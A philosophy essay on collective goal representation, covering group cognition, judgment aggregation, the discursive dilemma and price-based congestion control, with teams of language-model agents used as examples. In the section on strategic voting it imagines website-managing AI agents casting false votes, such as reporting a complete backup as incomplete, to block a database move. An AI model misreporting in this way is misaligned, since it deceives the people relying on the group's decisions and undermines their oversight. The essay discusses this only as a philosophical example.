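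A stricter reading requires that no member represent even part of the outcome as something to be achieved. Suppose a card on a warehouse wall has the number 1,000 on it. One clerk counts the boxes in stock. Another subtracts the count from the number on the card, without knowing what either number is for. A third types the result into a machine, which orders that many boxes. The warehouse keeps about 1,000 boxes, and if someone writes 800 on the card instead, the stock falls to about 800 as boxes are sold. The clerks have their own aims, such as subtracting correctly, but none aims at any level of stock.

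The condition could also mean that members may represent the outcome as long as none endorses it. Three flatmates want the heating at 17°C, 19°C and 24°C, and they agree to set it to the average. All three know that this means 20°C, but none of them wants that temperature. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue from voting rules that a group's judgments can differ from its members' in a similar way.

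Someone who examined the members one at a time could work out the design of the house by combining what the builders know, but would learn nothing about the stock target from the clerks. The flatmates don't strictly meet the no-member condition, since each represents the temperature they end up with. The warehouse is therefore the hardest test of whether a group can represent something that none of its members represents.

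### A ship's position

The naval navigation team that Edwin Hutchins studied is a well-known case of a group working something out together. One person can usually navigate alone, but the team takes over when a ship enters or leaves port, because the work can then be too much for one person. A single bearing, the compass direction of a landmark, shows only that the ship is somewhere on a line through that landmark. A bearing on a second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. A third line provides a check.

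The ship's position therefore depends on what several sailors have seen, on the compass and on the chart of the landmarks. Hutchins argues in *Cognition in the Wild* that a system like this has cognitive properties that differ from those of the people in it. Watching the crews convinced him that cognitive accomplishments can be joint, "not attributable to any individual".

However, the sailor who plots the lines sees where they cross, so at least one member represents the position, even though no one worked it out alone. For no member to represent it, a machine would have to plot the lines and send the result somewhere other than to a sailor, and one could then ask whether the machine is a member.

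Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, separates groups, which consist of people, from "hybrids", which also include instruments and computers. Alexander Bird had described a scientific community in which laboratory robots or automatic weather stations produce the knowledge. Epstein replies that if a hybrid can know things, it is no surprise that its knowledge depends on more than people's minds. The line between members and instruments is harder to draw in a group of AI agents. If a goal is stored only in a shared database, whether any member represents it depends on whether the database counts as a member or as equipment. That is partly a choice of words, so it is more useful to ask where the goal is stored and what uses it.

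Epstein thinks that members' attitudes don't fully determine a group's attitudes, even in groups made up only of people. He compares a group's attitudes to the Barnes Collection. Albert Barnes made the works into a collection, but he had no part in making any of them. Similarly, a group's attitude may depend on things that play no part in its members' attitudes. But Barnes is not one of the works in the collection. So even if Epstein is right, it doesn't follow that the group has a representation beyond those of its members.

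### Specialised parts that work together

Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, argues that a person's representations often depend on representations in simpler subsystems of the mind, and that a group's representations can arise in a similar way from those of its members. He set out conditions for this in a later book, *Macrocognition*. Tollefsen, in a review also titled *Macrocognition*, lists them:

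- The group has specialised subsystems, each of which works on a particular task.
- Local links between these subsystems combine their representations into larger ones.
- At each link, the subsystems use a limited shared language, while most of what goes on inside each one stays hidden from the others.

The navigation team seems to fit these conditions fairly well. The sailors on deck and the plotter need only a shared way of naming landmarks and stating bearings. The sailors don't need to know how to plot a position, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmarks.

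Huebner also says we should not attribute a mind to a group if its structure merely serves the goals of a few powerful people, or if its behaviour results from simple rules that each member follows, as when termites build a nest. He excludes groups that only combine judgments of the kind their members already make. According to Tollefsen, he thinks that few real groups meet all his conditions. His best candidates are crime scene investigation teams and large research groups in high-energy physics. Tollefsen is more optimistic, and suggests that much of the difficulty comes from his theory of mind, which requires a group to have internal representations.

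Huebner's conditions help explain what the builders lack. Each blueprint guides the work on only one floor, and nothing guides the construction of the house as a whole. If the ground floor comes out too narrow and nobody tells the builder of the floor above, the two floors won't fit together. If the builders exchanged measurements and adjusted their blueprints to fit, the blueprints together could guide the work as a single plan would, even if no builder ever saw all of them.

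### Do the members' states explain everything?

Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, argues that we have no reason to believe in a group's mental states unless they explain something. For example, the votes of the hiring committee, the messages between staff and the actions of whoever sent the offer already explain why Microsoft hired an employee called Sally. People might also explain the hire by saying that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, but an intention that belonged to the company itself would add nothing to the explanation.

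Rupert makes the same point about animals looking for food. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals often go to the first site and 20% to the second. The behavior of individuals can explain why the population seems to have solved the problem of using its food efficiently. A single great tit divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each. If someone released 100 great tits, they would spread out in about the right proportions without any further decision by the flock.

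Huebner objected that an earlier version of this argument would also show that people have no representations, since events in a person's neurons presumably explain everything the person does. Rupert answers that people have independent evidence of their own mental states. He puts more weight on the point that neurons, unlike a company's employees, don't have beliefs. Psychology describes patterns in behaviour that neuroscience can't easily express, whereas attributing beliefs to a company only adds more states of the kind its employees already have.

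Huebner accepts that moving from members' beliefs to a group's beliefs introduces nothing new in kind, unlike moving from neurons to beliefs. But he argues that a corporation might issue the same press release whatever its employees' exact thoughts were, so someone who predicted the release by tracking each employee's thoughts would miss what these cases have in common. Rupert doubts that such patterns show anything new when they are simply combinations of states we already accept.

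His argument works well where the members all represent the outcome. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert (2019) imagines an appeal court whose judges all vote to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes the accused is guilty. One judge may be following precedent, while another fears a riot if the accused goes free. Once we know the judges' reasons, we don't need to suppose that the court believes the accused is guilty. The same applies to the flatmates, whose preferences and agreement explain the 20°C.

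The warehouse is different because nothing in the clerks' minds specifies a level of stock. Rupert's explanations include the physical things that people handle, so his explanation of the stock level would have to mention the card, and calling the card a goal representation doesn't add another cause. We have the same reasons to call the card a representation as we have to call a thermostat's setting one, though Rupert could describe the card as mere ink that leads a clerk to subtract from 1,000.

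### Evidence that groups think as people do

Rupert also asks for evidence that a group's beliefs and desires are the same kind of state as a person's. People might be using "belief" for two different kinds of state, just as they use "jade" for two different minerals.

He proposes a test based on how scientists extend their models. Physicists can start with a simple equation for an ideal pendulum, then add a term for friction and another for an outside force. The resulting family of equations describes many physical systems, which is evidence that they are all harmonic oscillators. Similarly, if scientists could describe what goes on in a group by adjusting their best model of human cognition, that would be evidence that the group thinks.

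Rupert's own model treats the mind as a lasting set of mechanisms that work together in many overlapping combinations. For example, mechanisms that detect edges, judge distance and control movement help a person avoid obstacles and also contribute to other behaviour. He measures how closely mechanisms belong together by how likely some are to contribute when others do. Four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour already give 50 such probabilities.

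Some groups might have a structure like this, but Rupert sees two obstacles. Most groups do only a few things, such as issuing court decisions or piloting a ship. Their members are also more flexible than the group, whereas a person is more flexible than any single mechanism in their brain. A group of AI systems could avoid the second obstacle if it combined narrow programs, such as one for vision and one for planning, into a system that could do far more than any one of them. A team of language-model agents with one fixed task probably would not, because each agent could already do many other things.

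However, a system can represent a goal without thinking as people do. A thermostat has nothing like the range of behaviour that Rupert requires, yet its setting seems to be a simple goal representation. His demand for evidence is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that groups have minds than to the claim that they can represent goals.

### Lifting a piano

Ludwig examines a principle that Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone proposed in 2010. They held that a group's process is cognitive if we would call it cognitive when it happened in someone's head. In one of their examples, people in a network each choose a colour, and they succeed when no two neighbours have the same one. An individual would need to plan and backtrack to solve this puzzle, so Theiner and his colleagues took the group's success as evidence of group cognition.

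Ludwig replies that the same reasoning would give a group muscles. The sentence "We lifted a piano" can mean either of two things:

(each x of us)(∃e)(agent(e, x) and lifting(e, a piano))

(∃e)(each x of us)(agent(e, x) and lifting(e, a piano))

Here ∃e means "there is an event e". The upper formula describes a separate lifting for each person, while the lower one describes a single lifting to which everyone contributes. Neither includes a further agent that does the lifting. Ludwig analyses "We solved the puzzle" in the same way, so that sentence can be true even if only the members have minds.

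He also thinks the 2010 principle is either false or useless, depending on what counts as the same process. If two processes are the same whenever their inputs and outputs match, the principle is false, because how a system gets from input to output matters to whether it is thinking. If their inner steps must match too, we already need to know whether those steps are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head doesn't help. Ludwig makes similar points about transactive memory, in which people remember different parts of a task and know who remembers what.

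Ludwig allows that a group could in principle have a mind. His requirement for solving a problem is close to the representation criterion but stricter, because a system must represent the problem as its own and intentionally try to solve it. People who cross a campus may wear a short network of paths between the buildings, but Ludwig says they haven't solved a problem if none of them was trying to find such a network. If the university's planners had arranged for the paths to form, the planners would have solved it. By the same reasoning, keeping 1,000 boxes in stock is the achievement of whoever wrote the card, and the clerks are only the means.

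But Ludwig accepts that a representation can be distributed across a group's members, as in his example of the blueprints. He denies only that it belongs to a further mind. Someone who thinks groups can have goal representations could agree that there is no further mind and still hold that several members, or the records they share, can represent an outcome together.

In another of Ludwig's examples, three people work on a problem in turn, each spending a lifetime on it and building on the previous person's work. He concludes that there was no group cognition, since the three did not exist at the same time. If they left notes, though, the notes could preserve the goal while nobody was working on it. His conclusion about minds would still stand, but it would be harder to say that the goal existed only in people's heads.

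### Who gives a chart its meaning?

Notes and charts seem to have meaning only because people give it to them. Philosophers call this derived content, and contrast it with original content, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Huebner gives the example of a skull and crossbones on a bottle of home-made spirits. The symbol means "strong drink" only because the maker or a customer interprets it that way. He also describes the Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing figure that beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. A person hidden in its cabinet chose the moves, so any plans the Turk seemed to have were that person's.

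Huebner considers Rupert's version of this objection the most troubling one for collective minds. On one theory of content, a state represents something if it has acquired the function of indicating that thing to the system. Rupert argues that a court's written opinion doesn't indicate anything by itself, because its meaning depends on the people who write and interpret it. Daniel Dennett would reply that nothing has original content, not even a person's thoughts. Huebner finds this reply tempting but doesn't rely on it, because he thinks the case for collective minds needs a stronger foundation.

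The representation criterion can allow for derived content. A thermostat's setting stands for the temperature of a room partly because of what its designer built it to do, and it still controls the heating. But derived content raises doubt about whether the goal belongs to the group. If the warehouse's owner wrote 1,000 on the card, the goal may be the owner's rather than the group's.

Suppose, though, that the owner dies and the clerks keep following the owner's old rules, raising the number on the card when boxes run out and lowering it when boxes go to waste. After some years, the card reads 1,340, a number nobody chose. It is there because of how well earlier numbers worked. On David Papineau's theory, which ties content to function, the card might represent a stock level for the warehouse even if no clerk understands it. The goal would still depend partly on the owner, because the clerks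 follow the owner's rules.

The objection changes if language-model agents replace the clerks and a file replaces the card. Philosophers disagree about whether language models understand what they read. If they do, an agent could give the file meaning just as a human reader could. But an agent that read and understood the whole entry would represent the goal, so the no-member condition would fail, at least while the agent was reading the entry. If language models don't understand what they read, the file's meaning would have to come instead from the people whose language the models learned, or from what the file does in the group.

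Agents may also remember less than clerks. A clerk who knows what a card is for will usually still know the next day. If agents start each session with no memory of the last one, the file may be the only place where the group's current goal is stored between sessions. If each agent sees only a few lines of the file, perhaps none of them ever represents the whole goal.

An investigator who reads the file as ordinary English could misunderstand it. Suppose the agents have come to treat "hold" in the file as an instruction to buy more stock. If content depends on use, "hold" now means "buy" in this group. The investigator could find this out by changing the word and watching what the agents do.

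### From a position to a destination

The plotted position shows only where the ship is. To steer the ship, the crew also need a representation of where it should go, such as a planned route to a berth, and must act on the difference between the two. An officer normally knows the destination and gives the orders. So even if the team could work out the ship's position without any sailor representing it, at least one member would still represent the goal.

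A group can also divide up a destination. Suppose one sailor knows only its latitude and another only its longitude. In open water, the first steers the ship north or south until the latitude is right, and the second steers it east or west until the longitude is right. The ship arrives at a place that neither could have pointed to on a chart. If someone had given the first sailor a different latitude, the ship would have arrived somewhere else. The two numbers together meet the four conditions for a goal representation, although each sailor represents only one of them.

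Rupert could fairly reply that the two half-goals explain everything the ship does. An investigator could also find out where it was going by asking both sailors. In the warehouse, asking every clerk about their goals would not reveal the stock target. The investigator would have to notice the card and try changing the number.

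## Plans produced by aggregating members' judgments

A group can also get its plan from a voting rule, a fixed procedure that combines the judgments each member submits into a result the group acts on. When agents compose a plan together in text, some agent writes each sentence, but a voting rule can produce a plan that no member wrote. The members may all know the plan and reject it, or none of them may ever have thought of it.

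### A plan that every agent rejects

Suppose three language-model agents look after a company's website and have to decide whether to move its database to a new server tonight. They agree that they should move it if the backup is complete, the new server is large enough and traffic will be light, and otherwise leave it where it is. Each agent doubts a different one of these premises.

| | Backup complete | Server large enough | Traffic light | Move tonight |
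|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every premise passes by two votes to one. If the group votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it moves the database, although all three agents think it should stay. If the agents vote on the move itself, they reject it unanimously, but the group has then accepted three premises that together require it. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can't always follow its majority on every question and also be consistent, even when each member is consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same problem earlier in courts with several judges.

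An agent has to represent moving the database in order to vote against it, so the members do represent the plan the group has adopted. But none of them has a state that works to bring the move about. The dilemma therefore meets the no-member condition only if the condition allows members to represent an outcome that none of them endorses.

Suppose instead that the agents receive only the three factual questions, and a program starts the move if all three answers are yes. The agents may then not know what their answers are for. But the programmer knew, and had in mind the rule's only two possible outcomes, moving the database and leaving it where it is.

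### A budget nobody proposed

A rule that combines numbers can produce a result its programmer never considered. Suppose three agents each propose a way to divide ten hours of computing time among three experiments, and a program takes the median (the middle figure) for each experiment.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Agent B | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
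| Agent C | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Nobody proposed an equal split or an unused hour. The hour is left over because the program sets the hours for each experiment separately, while the total depends on all three. The database vote fails in a similar way, since each premise is decided by a separate majority. Averaging the proposals for each experiment would have kept the total at ten hours, with three hours and 20 minutes for each.

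No agent needs to have represented the division (3, 3, 3) before the program calculated it. If the program also assigns the time, the agents never need to see the division. The programmer doesn't need to have thought of it either, because the program contains a method for finding middle figures, not a list of possible budgets.

However, each figure in the result comes from an agent. Agent A proposed three hours for the second experiment, agent B for the third and agent C for the first. With an odd number of proposals, the median is always a figure that some agent proposed, so the agents resemble builders who each have the blueprint for one floor. Averaging removes even this connection, since no agent proposed three hours and 20 minutes for any experiment.

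### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

One might hope to avoid the discursive dilemma by replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule. List and Pettit (2002) proved that this is impossible if the rule has to meet some conditions that look modest. Their theorem applies to groups of two or more that judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negations of all of these. No rule can satisfy all of the following:

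- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member submitted which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are complete and consistent.

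A case with three agents, which leaves out the question about traffic, shows why. One agent believes that the backup is complete and that the server is large enough. Another accepts only the claim about the backup, and the third accepts only the claim about the server. Two agents then believe that the backup is complete, two believe that the server is large enough, and two believe that these claims are not both true. Under anonymity, only the number of supporters matters. Each of the three propositions has two supporters, so under systematicity the rule must accept all three or reject all three. The group contradicts itself either way, because if the rule rejects all three, the group holds that neither claim is true and also that both are.

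A group has to give up at least one of these conditions. In the premise-based procedure, members vote on the premises and the group deduces the conclusion. This gives up systematicity, because the group's judgment about the move no longer depends on what members think of it. Letting one agent decide everything gives up anonymity.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) examines what happens if a group gives up universal domain instead. Majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The agents deciding about the database can't be lined up this way. When an odd number of members can, the middle member is in the majority on every question, so the group's full set of judgments is one that this member already holds.

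### List and Pettit's group agents

List and Pettit later argued in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. According to Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), they define an agent as something that has beliefs about its environment, desires about how that environment should be, and the ability to act on both. On this functional account, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The result of a vote, stored in a file, could therefore be a group's desire if it played the right role in the group's actions. This makes List and Pettit's account compatible with the representation criterion, unlike accounts on which behaviour alone is enough for a collective goal.

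In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) says that an agent's attitudes should be consistent with one another, its beliefs should be true as far as possible, and it should act on its attitudes. Moen excludes groups that a dictator or a fixed subgroup controls.

The impossibility theorem is List and Pettit's main reason for thinking that a group's attitudes can be its own. Two teams of website agents could have identical judgments, yet one team votes on the premises and moves the database, while the other votes on the move itself and leaves the database where it is. The agents' judgments alone can't explain this difference. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its judgments consistent has a "surprising degree of autonomy", because it must sometimes depart from what most of its members think.

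Pettit also thinks that a group needs feedback on its own judgments to stay consistent. One of his five elements of group agency is what he calls constructing a voice. In the procedure he favours, members look at how the group has voted, notice any conflict and discuss which judgment to change. This matters most when related questions come up at different times. Suppose the website agents vote on Monday to keep every log for a year, on Tuesday to buy no more storage, and on Wednesday to log every request. The disks can't hold that much, so the group can carry out any two of these policies but not all three. Each of the three agents supports a different pair, so every policy passes by two votes to one. No agent has contradicted itself, so the agents will find the conflict only if they check the group's judgments as well as their own.

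Agents that start each day with no memory of the last one would need a record of past votes to do this. The agent that spots the conflict also has to read all three decisions together, so at least one member represents the group's policy as a whole. A mechanical rule avoids that. For example, a program could automatically reject any proposal that conflicts with earlier decisions, as Wednesday's does. But if the questions had come up in the opposite order, the group would log every request, buy no more storage and stop keeping each log for a year. The person or program that set the order would therefore determine the policy, perhaps without realising it.

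### Are the members in control?

Moen uses this kind of influence to argue against List and Pettit. He accepts that majorities can be inconsistent and that a group may need to depart from its members' judgments, but he denies that this means the group itself controls the result. Like Rupert, he thinks there is no need to attribute beliefs or desires to a group if those of its members explain what it does. List and Pettit also accept this principle of parsimony.

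According to Moen, members can control the result in two ways. Whoever sets the agenda can choose which propositions the group votes on. In the database case, an agent that wanted to prevent the move could put only the move itself to a vote, and one that wanted it to go ahead could put the premises to a vote instead. Members can also vote strategically. Agent A believes the server is large enough, but if it had voted that it wasn't, that premise would have failed two to one and the database would have stayed where it was. Agents B and C could each have stopped the move with one false vote too.

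Moen infers that members who know all this and still vote honestly must care more about the group's judgment on a premise than about the conclusion. If they cared more about the conclusion, they would have misreported their views on a premise. On his account, the members' preferences determine the outcome more than the procedure does. In support, he cites Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who proved separately in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes, any voting rule that isn't a dictatorship can give someone a reason to vote dishonestly. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgments on connected propositions.

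Strategic voting is also a problem for the idea that a group agent tracks the truth. Suppose all three website agents can see that the backup is complete, but two of them want to prevent the move and vote that it isn't. The group then officially believes something that every member knows is false. This is easy to explain by what the two agents wanted, but not by treating the group as a rational agent with access to its members' information, since every member had the evidence. List and Pettit describe members as the group's "eyes and ears", but Moen points out that members, unlike eyes, can have reasons to lie.

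Moen concludes that group agency is a useful fiction. Scholars of international relations, for instance, can predict what a country will do by supposing that it wants to reduce its defence spending, without believing that the country has a mind.

List and Pettit already knew that members could vote strategically and did not think this threatened their view. A realist about group agents can point out that List and Pettit never claimed a group acts without its members. Like Huebner, they compare a group's members to a person's neurons. The premises a team has accepted may predict its next step regardless of which members voted for them. Moen answers that the comparison fails because people, unlike neurons, act strategically. They do differ in this way, but a pattern in the group's decisions could still persist as members with different strategies joined and left.

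Moen's method of inferring the agenda setter's preferences is a weaker part of his case. He says we can understand the outcome as the agenda setter's construction "whichever way it goes". On his account, if the group accepts the move, the agenda setter must have cared about a premise, and if it rejects the move, about the conclusion. An explanation that fits either result needs independent evidence of what the agenda setter wanted. Moen also allows that an agenda setter might follow a procedure on principle, but says their decision still has a crucial effect on the outcome. That is true, but a person can affect an outcome without aiming at it.

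The budget is harder for him to explain through strategy. Suppose each agent cares about each experiment separately, prefers a figure as near as possible to its own, and lets the leftover hour go unused. Agent A wants six hours for the first experiment, but the other proposals are one and three, so the median can't exceed three however high a figure A reports. A gets the three hours it wants for the second experiment. It wants one hour for the third, but the other proposals are three and six, so the median can't fall below three. Agents B and C are in the same position. No agent can gain by misreporting, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that members may rank the outcomes in any order.

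Moen could still say that three honest proposals and a rule explain the budget completely. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to attribute a mind to the group. But none of the proposals contains the equal split. The members and their rule can be enough to explain where a plan came from, even when no member represented the plan.

His argument may also apply less well to some AI agents than to people. An agent can vote strategically only if it knows that it is voting and knows something about the rule. A developer could ask three models for estimates without telling them that a program will combine the answers. The models' ignorance would weaken the case that members control the group, but it wouldn't make the group autonomous, because the developer would still control the agenda.

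### Votes among language models

Most research on voting among language-model agents has examined whether it makes their answers more accurate. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of reaching the group's final answer, changing nothing else. Voting methods did 13.2% better than the alternatives on reasoning tasks, while methods that required agreement did 2.8% better on tests of knowledge. Adding agents improved the results, but more rounds of discussion before a vote made them worse.

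Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from that of counting votes. On seven benchmarks, a majority vote among the agents' first answers accounted for most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate. They explain this with a model in which discussion is as likely to move an agent away from the right answer as toward it, so the agent's expected belief in that answer stays the same between rounds.

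These results support voting as a way to get accurate answers, but they don't show that a group that votes has a goal. The agents vote on the answer to a question someone has given them. If 12 of 20 agents say that a sum comes to 408, the group's answer is meant to match the facts, as a belief is. A single question also can't produce the discursive dilemma, which requires several connected propositions. The danger arises when developers use the same method to settle a plan one step at a time, because the agents may choose a sensible option at each step and still end up with a plan whose steps conflict.

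### When a result becomes a goal

The budget of (3, 3, 3) could be just a tally. A researcher studying how language models share resources might calculate it, enter it in a table and do nothing else with it. But if a scheduling program read the budget and ran each experiment until it had used its three hours, the gap between the hours used and the hours allotted would control the program's behaviour, much as the gap between a room's temperature and the setting controls a thermostat.

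A typing error shows how the two uses differ. Suppose someone copies the result as (3, 3, 4). This is wrong as a record of the vote, and anyone who notices should correct it, but the scheduler will give the third experiment four hours. The figures therefore have one direction of fit for someone checking the vote and the opposite one for the scheduler.

An investigator can apply the editing test by changing the stored result, but needs to know how often the system recalculates it. If the program recalculates the medians every minute from the agents' saved proposals, it will soon replace an edited figure, so the edit will have little effect. To change the budget permanently, the investigator would have to edit the proposals or the rule. In such a system, the proposals and the rule together determine what the group pursues, and the stored budget is closer to a regularly updated report of their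 result.

A scheduler that only counts hours is also very inflexible. If the machine running the second experiment breaks down after an hour, the scheduler may just wait. An agent could look for another machine, but it would need to know that two more hours were due. If it learned this by reading the whole budget, the no-member condition would no longer hold. The developer could instead tell each agent the number of hours budgeted for one experiment. Each agent could then find another machine after a breakdown, and the group would pursue an equal split without any agent knowing that the split was equal.

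## Prices as candidate representations of a collective goal

If something outside the members' heads can represent a group's goal, a market price looks like a good candidate. It is a public number that can guide what thousands of people do, though most of them don't know why it has moved. It responds to what people do and can change each time someone buys or sells, whereas a vote combines what members say they believe or want.

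### The price of tin

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge needed to plan an economy never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge is too local and short-lived to send to a central board as statistics. For Hayek, the economic problem is how people can use knowledge that no one has in full.

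Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without knowing why. Some switch to substitutes, which become scarcer too, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for those. Hayek calls the price "a kind of symbol" and compares producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He also compares prices to the numerical values that one person planning a small economy would attach to each scarce resource. Without those values, even a planner who knew everything about the economy would have to rework the whole plan after every small change.

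This comparison is probably the best reason to look for a group's goal in its prices. If prices do for a group what values do for a person, they might be the group's values. But Hayek thinks it very significant that tin users need not know whether supply has fallen or demand has risen. A price that rises in either case can't show what the tin is for. Hayek attributes the goals to individuals, who use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

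### A price as a multiplier

Mathematics makes the gap between a price and a goal easier to see. Suppose two laboratories share a computer that is free for 12 hours a day. Laboratory A gets x hours, which are worth log x to it, and laboratory B gets y hours, which are worth 2 log y. The (natural) logarithms mean that each extra hour is worth less than the one before. To get the most total value from the computer, someone has to

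maximise log x + 2 log y, subject to x + y ≤ 12.

The standard method attaches a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the limit on hours:

L = log x + 2 log y − λ(x + y − 12).

At the best division, a tiny change in x or y makes no difference to L, so 1/x = λ and 2/y = λ. A little more time must be worth the same to both laboratories, because otherwise moving time from one to the other would increase the total value. Since x = 1/λ and y = 2/λ add up to 12, λ = 3/12 = 0.25. A gets four hours and B gets eight.

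The multiplier measures what extra capacity is worth. With 13 hours instead of 12, the total value would be about 0.24 higher. The multiplier also works as an ordinary price. If the computer's owner charged 0.25 per hour, A would buy four hours and B would buy eight, even if neither knew the other existed.

If A and B swap weights, so that A's hours are worth 2 log x and B's are worth log y, the price is still 0.25, but A gets eight hours and B gets four. With weights a and b and a capacity of C hours, the price is (a + b)/C, which doesn't depend on who has which weight. Someone who saw only the price could not tell whether the laboratories were heading for (4, 8) or (8, 4).

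Different prices can also lead to the same outcome. In *Optimization Flow Control—I*, Low and Lapsley (1999) studied computer networks in which data may cross several links, each with its own price. They note that the best sending rates are unique but the prices need not be, because each sender responds to the sum of the prices along its path. Suppose the laboratories needed two machines at once, each free for 12 hours. Prices of 0.10 and 0.15 would lead to the same division as prices of 0.25 and zero.

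### Editing the price and editing the capacity

The owner can find the right price without knowing the weights, by raising it when demand exceeds capacity and lowering it when hours go unused. Low and Lapsley derive this rule for network links:

new price = old price + γ × (demand − capacity).

Here γ is a small positive number that sets the speed of adjustment, and the price never goes below zero. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the computer's price starts at 0.20. A asks for five hours and B for ten, which together is three more than are available, so the price rises to 0.23. Demand falls to about 13 hours, and the price rises to 0.24, then gradually towards 0.25.

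Low and Lapsley prove that, under certain conditions on the utility functions, this process approaches the best rates from any starting point if the steps are small enough. The proof extends to links and senders that use outdated information, as long as the time between updates is bounded. But Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that tâtonnement, an idealised auction that adjusts prices to make supply equal demand, can fail to reach equilibrium even in simple economies (Sunder, 2023, *The importance of structural rationality*).

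The adjustment rule gives an investigator two numbers to edit, the price and the capacity. These are the results for the shared computer, using the original weights:

| Edit | Final price | A's hours | B's hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Set the price to 0.50, then let the rule run | 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Set the price to 0.50 and switch off the rule | 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
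| Change the capacity in the rule to 9 | 0.33 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

When someone raises the price to 0.50, the laboratories cut their use to six hours. The rule then lowers the price, which falls below 0.26 within eight rounds. The raised price is like a false thermometer reading, which the next measurement corrects. With the rule switched off, the raised price lasts, but the system still has no new target. If B later lost interest in the computer, total use would fall and nothing would bring it back to six hours.

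Changing the capacity in the rule has a different effect. The total settles at nine hours and stays there when circumstances change. If A's weight doubled, for example, each laboratory would get four and a half hours, still nine in total. The capacity figure therefore seems to meet the four conditions for a goal representation about as well as a thermostat's setting does. However, it represents only the total number of hours used, not how the laboratories divide them or the greatest possible total value.

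The rule cannot always meet even this modest goal. If each laboratory wanted only five hours even when the computer was free of charge, the price would fall to zero and two hours would go unused, because the rule has no other way to fill them. The capacity figure can also be a report. If a technician installs a second computer and nobody updates the 12, the report is false, even though the rule still uses the figure as a target. The figure's direction of fit depends on whether someone is using it to describe the machines or to control demand.

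The two weights and the capacity together determine (4, 8), but they need not represent it. Unlike the two sailors who each know one coordinate of a destination, laboratory A has no state that stands for its part, four hours. It would take eight if the price halved. Hayek objected to a similar argument by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had claimed that consumers who value finished goods automatically value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that one valuation can follow from others only in a mind that has all the relevant facts. That is too strong as a claim about logic, since premises have consequences whether or not anyone puts them together, but it is a good point about representation. Until the laboratories reach (4, 8) by trial and error, nothing in the system need stand for it.

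### Sharing the internet

The internet uses a similar form of control on a far larger scale. When computers send data faster than a link can carry it, the link delays or drops some of the data. Under TCP, the set of rules that controls much internet traffic, a typical sender gradually speeds up and then slows down sharply when it detects congestion. It has no information about how many other senders share its links.

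In *Rate control in communication networks* (1998), Kelly, Maulloo and Tan showed that general versions of such rules are stable around an optimum for the whole network, where capacity is shared in a way they call proportionally fair. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion* summarises an earlier paper by Frank Kelly, in which the network shares resources in proportion to what users choose to pay. The two laboratories follow the same pattern. A pays 0.25 for each of its four hours, or 1 in total, while B pays 2 and gets twice as much time.

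*A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms* (Low, 2003) applied this idea to specific versions of TCP and to the methods links use to manage their queues. In this model, the sending rates correspond to the laboratories' hours, and measures of congestion correspond to the price. Senders and links together carry out a calculation that maximises total utility within the network's capacity. *An Empirical Validation of a Duality Model of TCP and Queue Management* (Athuraliya and Low, 2001) had already supported the model with simulations.

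The senders need very little information for this. Low and Lapsley admit that their basic method couldn't run on the internet, because senders would have to report their rates to the links and receive prices in return. They describe later versions in which links estimate the traffic and send back only a mark that is either present or absent. A sender can estimate the price of its path from these marks, so Hayek's symbol can be as small as a single bit.

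Kelly and colleagues call the total that the network maximises its "implicit objective function". They use it as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps moving in one direction until a system settles, which mathematicians use to prove that the system will settle. A marble in a bowl also has a Lyapunov function, its energy, which friction reduces until the marble comes to rest. Finding such a function therefore shows where a system will converge without showing that the system pursues anything.

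The editing test gives the same result. An analyst can rewrite the utility function on paper without affecting the network, because the senders don't use it. The function depends on the senders' rules, so if an engineer changes how sharply senders slow down, the network settles at different rates and the analyst has to find a new function to describe them.

Engineers can also start by choosing the objective. Low and Lapsley chose total utility and then derived rules for the senders and links that would maximise it. They describe this as a way to steer a whole network towards a desirable state. Here the engineers represent the goal, but the finished network may still contain no statement of it, just as a network whose rules came from trial and error may not.

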